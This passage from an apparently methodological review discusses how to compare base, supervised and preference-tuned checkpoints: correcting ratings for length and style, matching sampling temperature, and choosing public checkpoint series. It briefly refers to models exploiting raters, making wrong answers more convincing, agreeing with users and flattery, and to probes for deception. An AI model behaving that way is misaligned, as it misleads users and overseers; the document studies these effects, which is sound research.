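This kind of regression works only if the two models' lengths overlap. Stiennon and colleagues trained the supervised models only on summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, partly to ensure that overlap. When they applied the models to news articles, the PPO model's summaries averaged 175 characters, with a standard deviation of 30, while a model trained on news summaries averaged 316. Using a different regression of ratings on length, they estimated that longer summaries from the PPO model would score better, but this extrapolates to lengths the model almost never produced.

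Researchers can also ask raters to adjust for length themselves. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), raters imagined that each summary had a budget equal to its own length, then chose the one that had used its budget better. Length had an insignificant effect on quality under these instructions, so the researchers didn't need a statistical correction. In a study of exploitation, however, the instructions may also stop raters from making the mistakes that researchers are trying to measure.

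### Adjusting for style in public rankings

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena.ai, later applied the same idea to its public ranking of models. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) explains that the Arena's "style control" adds differences in length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry model. The adjusted scores estimate what people would prefer if every answer had the same style. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the style-controlled ranking has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025.

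Zilinskas and colleagues extended the method to vocabulary, readability and sentence structure. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Models that used a lot of formatting tended to fall, and more concise ones rose.

Adjusting for style did not bring the ranking closer to independent measures of ability, though it should have if style were only a distraction. Across 38 models with scores on a broad index of benchmark results, the correlation with that index was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. The difference between the first two is within the margin of error. Adjustment may remove real quality along with bias, so Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

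Votes on these sites have no gold label, so the adjustment treats well-organized answers the same whether they are right or wrong. A before-and-after study with gold labels can instead fit a regression to the wrong answers only, with acceptance as the outcome. The length term then measures how much more likely raters are to accept a wrong answer when it is longer.

Researchers should estimate the length coefficient from their own raters' judgments. *RSI Arena* reports coefficients of 0.17 and 0.39 for two stages of voting, compared with the 0.25 that Arena.ai published in 2024. The margins of error for the two stages overlap, but they are wide enough that using a coefficient from another study would be risky.

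Using a single coefficient to adjust for length could correct too little when the SFT checkpoint writes very short answers. In the French data, one standard deviation of extra length went with 45 percent higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6 percent among longer ones.

### Why equal temperatures do not give equal randomness

A sampler with temperature T raises the model's probability for each possible next token to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as T approaches zero the chance of picking the most likely token approaches one. Many researchers also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of p.

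Two models sampled at the same temperature can differ greatly in how random their choices are. Suppose a base model gives the right next token a probability of 60 percent and a wrong one 40 percent, while a preference-trained model gives them 95 and 5 percent. At T = 1, the base model picks the wrong token eight times as often. The researcher would need to lower its temperature to about 0.14 to bring its error rate down to 5 percent.

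Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, estimated how many plausible next tokens a model has on average. Assistants typically had two to five times fewer than their base models under the same settings. They also measured accuracy on science and mathematics questions under different settings, with worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | T = 0.6, top-p = 0.9 | T = 1.0, top-p = 1.0 |
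|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B base | 78.0% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 78.5% | 75.9% |
| Difference | 0.5 points | 12.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 54.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.0% | 50.5% |
| Difference | 9.0 points | 13.5 points |

Within each column, both models use the same settings. For the larger pair, a researcher would conclude from the first column that training barely changed accuracy, and from the second that it added 12 points. Most of those 12 points arise because the base model became less accurate when sampling was more random.

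Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, show how this happens. They examined 100 correct solutions to arithmetic problems at the points where the model was about to write a number. At some of these points, sampling a less likely number led to a wrong final answer. In one case, the most likely next number was 20, the correct price in dollars of a pair of cleats. When the sampler picked 30 instead, the model calculated 30 − 20 = 10 and gave a final answer of 105 instead of 115.

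*Llama 2* (2023), a report from Meta, gave an early sign that preference training changes the effect of a temperature setting. The developers sampled up to 100 answers to each prompt at several temperatures and recorded the highest reward-model score. With 10 to 100 answers, the RLHF model scored highest at temperatures between 1.2 and 1.3. The best temperature changed as training progressed, so the developers advised continuing to readjust it.

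One study measured how similar a model's answers to the same prompt were, using 10 creative and 10 factual prompts, 25 answers to each and temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. On creative prompts, raising the temperature made the RLHF models' answers more varied, much as it did for the SFT model. On factual prompts, later RLHF versions gave the same answer more consistently, even at high temperatures. The sample is small, but the results suggest that no single change of temperature can make an SFT model and an RLHF model equally random on every kind of question.

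The SFT checkpoint has the same problem in newer models. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew 16 answers per prompt from Olmo 3 7B checkpoints and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They sampled every checkpoint at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. In the Instruct lineage, SFT removed 38 percent of the base model's variety and DPO another 23 percent. In the Think lineage, SFT removed 62 percent and DPO only 4 percent. The effect of preference training on randomness therefore depends on how much SFT has already narrowed the answers. PPO also narrowed the summaries that Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues studied.

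Prompt format can also affect how varied a model's answers are. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five instruction-tuned models the same tasks at the same settings, either as a plain instruction or inside the usual chat template. Answers were generally less varied with the template. On one story-completion task, the Tulu 3 8B SFT checkpoint's diversity score was 0.56 with the plain instruction and 0.39 with the template, at the same temperature. A study that prompts a base model with plain text and an assistant with its chat template would count this difference as an effect of training.

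It is better to choose each model's temperature by the model's correctness on a separate set of questions than to match how varied the models' answers are, because nonsense also counts as variety. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models for open-ended computer programs. A Llama 3.1 base model seemed the most diverse by a standard measure, although very few of its programs were valid. When the researchers counted only variety among usable programs, preference-tuned models scored higher than base and SFT models. Choosing temperature by approval or reward would move the reference model toward what raters like, as the choice of a few-shot prefix did for GPT-3.

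### What to match, leave free and report

The main comparison should show how the models behave in ordinary use. A second comparison can test how much of the result depends on surface features.

| Feature | Main comparison | Second comparison | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping point | Same length limit and stopping rule | None needed | Share of answers cut off, for each model |
| Length | Leave free | Request the same length from both models, or adjust statistically | Typical length and both false-positive rates |
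| Headings, lists and bold text | Leave free | Remove from both models' answers | Average number per answer and both false-positive rates |
| Tone | Leave free | None needed | A random sample of answers from each model |
| Temperature and top-p | Best setting for each model, chosen on separate questions | Same settings for both | All settings, with correctness under each |

As an exception, length and layout should not be left free for the prompted base model, because they would then depend on which examples the researcher chose. The examples should resemble the preference-trained model's answers in length and layout, but people who haven't seen those answers should write them, so that the examples don't also copy the model's way of persuading.

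Layout is the easiest feature to test. A program can remove the headings and bold text from a wrong answer without changing its words, and different raters can judge the two versions. Any difference in how often they accept it is an effect of layout. Length is harder to test, because shortening an answer also removes some of its content. The closest practical test is to ask both models for answers of the same length, as Naboulsi did in the citation study by requesting detailed paragraphs. Base models may ignore the request, so researchers need to check the lengths of the answers.

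## Public series of base, supervised and preference-tuned checkpoints

Few research groups can afford to train a language model through every stage, so many before-and-after studies use checkpoints that developers have published. A published series is suitable if it meets three conditions:

- The developer has released the weights from every stage.
- The documentation identifies the checkpoint that each stage started from.
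- The training data and recipe are public.

If a series leaves out the checkpoint from one stage, researchers will measure that stage's effect as part of the next one's. They may also subtract the wrong checkpoint's score if it is unclear which checkpoint a model was trained from. Public data and recipes let them check a suspected cause, or repeat a stage with one thing changed.

### The main series

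*CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists the exact repository for each of 21 checkpoints from seven lineages, and Naboulsi does the same for Tulu 3 and OLMo 2. The table includes most of these lineages and adds SmolLM3. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Series | Sizes | Public stages | Preference method | Gaps and complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 8, 70, 405 | Llama 3.1 base, SFT, DPO, final | DPO | Meta hasn't published the base model's training data |
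| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13, 32 | Base, SFT, DPO, final | DPO | No missing stage |
| Olmo 3 | 7, 32 | Base, then SFT, DPO and final for both Think and Instruct | DPO | Instruct's SFT didn't start from the base model |
| SmolLM3 | 3 | Base, midtraining, SFT, averaged preference checkpoint, long-context checkpoint, final | APO | The preference stage is public only as an average, and the final model is a merge |
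| Zephyr | 7 | Mistral 7B base, SFT, DPO | DPO | Mistral hasn't published the base model's training data |
| InternLM2 | 1.8, 7, 20 | Base, SFT, chat | RLHF | Training data not public, and a similarly named model is not the SFT model's parent |
| DeepSeekMath | 7 | Base, SFT, final | None (GRPO for mathematics) | Training data not public |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 8 | Qwen3 base, SFT, RLHF, later reinforcement-learning stages | RLHF | Qwen hasn't published the base model's training data |

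Most of these series use DPO or a related method. Only InternLM2 and Nemotron-Cascade have a public RLHF checkpoint to compare with the SFT checkpoint, so researchers have far fewer public models for studying reinforcement learning against a reward model.

A stage's label can also be incomplete. According to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the RLVR data for Olmo 3 7B Think includes general chat requests as well as mathematics, code and instruction-following. No simple program can check whether a chat answer is good, so some rewards in this stage may depend on judgments of quality. If the Instruct model's last stage uses a similar mix, this might help explain why that model agreed with users' opinions more often after RLVR.

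Researchers should also check that they have the right weights. Naboulsi recorded the exact revision of every checkpoint, since a developer can replace the files in a repository without changing its name. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* excluded the 2.8-billion-parameter model in Pythia, an older series of base models, because the release contained duplicate weights. Comparing file hashes before running tests would catch such duplicates.

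### Pairs with no public SFT checkpoint

Meta has released Llama 3.1 as a base model and an Instruct model, with no intermediate checkpoint. Qwen2.5 72B is also available as a base and an Instruct model. Researchers can use these pairs to calculate R−B but not R−S.

Naboulsi added Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and the two Qwen2.5 models to an analysis of 12 checkpoints from Tulu 3 and OLMo 2. The main effect was how much more a request for sources increased fabricated citations in trained models than in base models. Adding the three models lowered the estimated odds ratio from about 102 to 6.8, largely because Qwen's base model was unusual. The effect in percentage points changed much less, from 47.8 to 41.5. With so few base models, one unusual lineage can change an estimate a great deal.

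Tulu 3's SFT checkpoint is a poor substitute for the missing Llama 3.1 checkpoint. It shares a base model with Llama 3.1 Instruct, but Meta's model was not trained from it, and Huang and Cai's comparison of sibling models showed that a sibling is a poor substitute for a parent.

### How a wrong parent spoils a comparison

InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter chat model was trained with RLHF from an SFT model, which was trained from internlm2-base-7b. Another pretrained model, internlm2-7b, is easy to mistake for the base because of its name and because InternLM recommends it for most uses. In its documentation, InternLM describes internlm2-base-7b as a foundation model for others to adapt, and internlm2-7b as a version with further pretraining on general and specialized text.

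In an invented example, internlm2-base-7b answers 40 percent of questions correctly, and extra pretraining raises this to 50 percent in internlm2-7b. The SFT model, which never had the extra pretraining, scores 48 percent, and the chat model scores 55 percent.

| | Using internlm2-base-7b | Using internlm2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's score (B) | 40% | 50% |
| SFT − base (S−B) | +8 | −2 |
| Chat − SFT (R−S) | +7 | +7 |
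| Chat − base (R−B) | +15 | +5 |

A researcher who used internlm2-7b as the base model would conclude that SFT had made the model slightly worse and that preference training accounted for more than all of the gain. With the true parent, SFT accounts for just over half of the gain. The error equals the effect of the extra pretraining, which is 10 points here, and could be positive or negative. R−S is the same either way because it doesn't involve the base model.

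Liu, Du and colleagues avoided this mistake by reading the SFT model's documentation. They couldn't avoid a similar problem with the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, from an earlier Hugging Face series. Its SFT release is listed as trained from a parent model that handles 8,000 tokens of context, but their panel uses the standard published base model. They report the mismatch, but nobody has measured how much it matters.

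A developer's summary table can also mislead readers about which checkpoint a model was trained from. SFT for Olmo 3 7B Instruct followed SFT for Think, but Ai2 lists the Instruct models in one column as base, SFT, DPO and final, which makes each look like the parent of the next. According to *OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT Training Checkpoints*, the documentation for a published SFT run that follows Ai2's settings, the run started from step 42,856 of the Think run and added only 3,252 steps. The S−B in Liu, Du and colleagues' panel therefore includes the effect of Think's long training on reasoning.

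### What released stages can show

Comparing the stages of a series can show when a behaviour appears and whether the same pattern recurs across training recipes. Liu, Du and colleagues had copies of each checkpoint play one another for 200 rounds in games that test cooperation, such as one in which players decide whether to pay into a shared pool. The models could see either the last two rounds or the last 40. The table shows how much the longer history changed the cooperation rate, averaged over seven lineages and six games.

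| Stage | Change with the longer history |
|---|---|
| Base | −1.2 points |
| SFT | −8.1 points |
| Preference- or reward-trained | −10.9 points |

Longer histories made models less cooperative, and about 70 percent of the growth in this effect came with SFT. The remaining 2.8 points are the estimate of R−S, which had the same sign in six of the seven lineages, but its 95 percent range includes zero.

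That R−S also averages over different kinds of training, so it doesn't estimate the effect of any one method. Four of the seven final checkpoints come from DPO, two from RLHF and one from reinforcement learning for mathematics. The sign of R−S can also depend on the test. The later checkpoints contributed 8.6 points more often than the SFT checkpoints when models made a single decision about paying into a pool, but 0.8 points less often in repeated play.

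The choice of final checkpoint also matters. Nemotron-Cascade has seven public stages, and the instruction-following stage after RLHF raised cooperation in every setting. A study that stopped at RLHF would miss this increase.

Preference training can contribute more than SFT to other behaviours. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, counted how often models used the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", a phrase that readers often associate with chatbots. They gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to 12 checkpoints of about 7 or 8 billion parameters each, from five families. The figures below are increases in uses per 10,000 characters.

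| Series | Base to SFT | SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | +0.019 | +0.154 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.077 | +0.124 |

DPO accounts for about 90 percent of the rise in Tulu 3 and 60 percent in OLMo 2. These measurements are fragile, though, because excluding answers that reached the length limit reverses the direction of OLMo 2's change from base to SFT.

The preference data for both series are public, so Peng and colleagues could check whether the data favoured the phrase. In Tulu 3's 271,958 pairs, 86 preferred answers and 75 rejected answers contained it. In OLMo 2's 376,910 pairs, the counts were 253 and 200. After the researchers adjusted for length and the proportion of Chinese text, neither dataset showed a clear preference for the phrase. One answer accounted for 41 of the 145 uses in Tulu 3's preferred answers. The preference data may have caused the rise, but there is little evidence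 that they did.

Peng and colleagues also scored edited versions of the same answers with five public reward models. Three of them usually preferred "not X, but Y" to "Y, not X", even where the contrast added nothing. RLHF could therefore plausibly make this phrasing more common, but that doesn't explain the rise in Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, because DPO uses no reward model.

### Why stage comparisons are observational

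*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes its comparisons of OLMo 2's stages as observational and says they do not isolate the effect of one training objective. Even with the right parent checkpoint, R−S combines the effects of the objective, data, number of steps and training settings, and the developer released no versions that vary these separately.

Agreement between series is also weaker evidence than it seems. Naboulsi's three main lineages cover only two base models and two recipes, because Tulu 3 8B and 70B share both. Peng and colleagues found that the preference datasets for Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 share 264,594 prompts, which is 99.7 percent of Tulu 3's distinct prompts and 72 percent of OLMo 2's. If DPO has the same effect in both series, the shared data may be the reason.

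Researchers can still run experiments with public checkpoints by changing something themselves, as Naboulsi did with the prompt, but changing the prompt doesn't show which part of training made the models respond as they do.

To study training, researchers can train several copies of a public SFT checkpoint, as Blank and colleagues did when they compared preference datasets and methods on Olmo 3. Peng and colleagues propose a similar experiment for the phrase they study. They would keep the SFT checkpoint, prompts and amount of training fixed, edit only the preference pairs that contain the phrase, and repeat the training with several seeds.

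### Researchers who train their own lineages

Some groups train every stage themselves. Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) did so in *BODHI* because developers of popular models don't release the checkpoints between stages. To test whether RLVR makes models explore fewer lines of reasoning, they trained base models with 8 and 12 billion parameters on a stronger model's worked solutions, then with RLVR on mathematics problems. The models considered fewer distinct next steps after RLVR than before.

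They also trained two copies of the same base model, one on worked solutions and the other with RLVR alone. That design compares the two training methods but doesn't measure what RLVR adds to an already trained model, so they treat the first design as their main evidence. They have released their checkpoints, but none of the lineages includes preference training.

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models from scratch in *EvoLM*, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, using public data at every stage. This let them vary early training while keeping later training the same. In one experiment, they gave copies of a 1-billion-parameter model between zero and 42 billion tokens of extra pretraining on mathematics, followed by identical SFT and PPO with automatic checks. Without the extra pretraining, PPO sometimes left the model worse than SFT alone, for example when the researchers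 took a majority vote over 16 answers. PPO tended to help more as the amount of extra pretraining increased.

A released series couldn't have shown this, because it includes only one training history before SFT. But Qi, Nie and colleagues' models are small, were trained on one subject, and had no preference training. Saha and colleagues' lineages have fewer stages than a commercial recipe. Branching from a released SFT checkpoint, as Blank and colleagues did, gives a realistic starting point and control over the stage that matters for exploitation, and it takes much less compute than training from scratch.

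### Checkpoints from the middle of a run

Some developers also release checkpoints saved within a training stage. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3 3B checkpoints* contains 118 from the main pretraining run, about one for every 94 billion tokens. Ai2 has released checkpoints from Olmo 3's pretraining, midtraining and long-context stages.

Intermediate pretraining checkpoints could help researchers who want a base model from before the developer added instruction data. Hugging Face introduced instruction and reasoning datasets in the last of SmolLM3's three pretraining phases, so a checkpoint from the end of the second phase, after about 9.9 trillion tokens, would predate them.

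Qi, Nie and colleagues warn against treating such a checkpoint as a finished model. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 and 40 billion tokens and compared them with checkpoints saved at the same token counts in a 160-billion-token run. They then gave every model the same brief SFT. The mathematics scores are for the easiest level of the MATH benchmark.

| Pretraining tokens | Version | General benchmarks | Mathematics, one answer | Mathematics, any of 16 answers right |
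|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | Finished run | 46.4% | 2.8% | 17.9% |
| | Saved partway | 46.1% | 2.5% | 11.4% |
| 40 billion | Finished run | 49.4% | 3.0% | 18.0% |
| | Saved partway | 49.1% | 1.4% | 9.4% |

The versions score almost the same on the general benchmarks, but after SFT the checkpoints saved partway solved far fewer problems in 16 attempts. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, toward the end of a run, and checkpoints saved earlier haven't been through that stage. The single-answer scores are too low to be very informative, and larger models may behave differently.

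This is less of a problem when studying how one particular model changed, since the earlier checkpoint is its ancestor. But if researchers use the checkpoint to represent a model trained without instruction data, part of any later improvement might come from finishing the training run.

Checkpoints saved during reinforcement learning let researchers compare different amounts of training, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. Ai2 released several from Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero Code, a run that applied reinforcement learning on programming tasks directly to the base model. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* tested five of them with prompts that paired ten names with tasks and then asked for one name's task. Over 2,400 training steps, the share of correct answers fell from 59 to 51 percent. The decline suggests that training on code can weaken an unrelated skill, but it comes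 from a single run.

The same researchers found that a probe, a simple classifier that reads the right answer from a model's internal activations, can go out of date as the model is trained further. When they trained a probe on the base model and applied it unchanged to later checkpoints, its accuracy fell from 86.4 to 71.4 percent. When they retrained it for each checkpoint, accuracy fell only to 79.2 percent, so about half of the apparent loss came from using an old probe. Studies that track an internal sign of flattery or deception across training stages need to make the same check.

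The rewards in that run came from automatic checks, so the run can't show whether more preference training makes errors more convincing. Ai2's list of core Olmo 3 models includes one DPO checkpoint per lineage, too few to compare different amounts of DPO. Researchers can rerun DPO from the public SFT checkpoint and save their own checkpoints along the way, but the results would apply to the new run, not Ai2's.

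### What the series reveal about the largest closed systems

Most results from these series come from models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, although Tulu 3 also has a 405-billion version. The companies behind the largest closed systems don't publish their base, SFT or preference-tuned checkpoints, so outsiders can't calculate S−B or R−S for them. Naboulsi notes that comparing different closed models doesn't solve this, because all of them have had post-training and none is released with its base model. Naboulsi therefore makes no claims about closed or frontier models.

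Peng and colleagues found that five commercial models used the Mandarin phrase between 2.4 and 8.7 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, compared with 0.9 in human writing. Ten of the 12 open checkpoints used it fewer than 0.5 times. A researcher with only the open models would have concluded that language models use the phrase less than people do. The rate rose with SFT and DPO in the open series, and the same may have happened in the commercial models, but the open checkpoints did not indicate how high the rate would go.

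Size is only one possible reason for such a gap, since commercial developers also have their own data, more training stages and feedback from users. Even within a public series, an effect can reverse with size, as it did when Huang and Cai compared Olmo 3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters using plain speaker labels. Tulu 3 allows a cleaner comparison because its 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions share a recipe, but two sizes are weak grounds for predicting how a much larger model would behave.

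Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 are also of limited use for studies of human raters, because models supplied most of the preference judgments behind them. A company that trains on its users' ratings may create different errors.

Public series are better suited to showing that an effect can occur and to testing methods that a company could apply to its own checkpoints. Estimating how much preference training changes exploitation in a particular closed system would require that system's SFT checkpoint, so the company would have to run the comparison or give outsiders access. OpenAI had the necessary models when it built InstructGPT, and Højmark and colleagues used non-public checkpoints in their work on o3.
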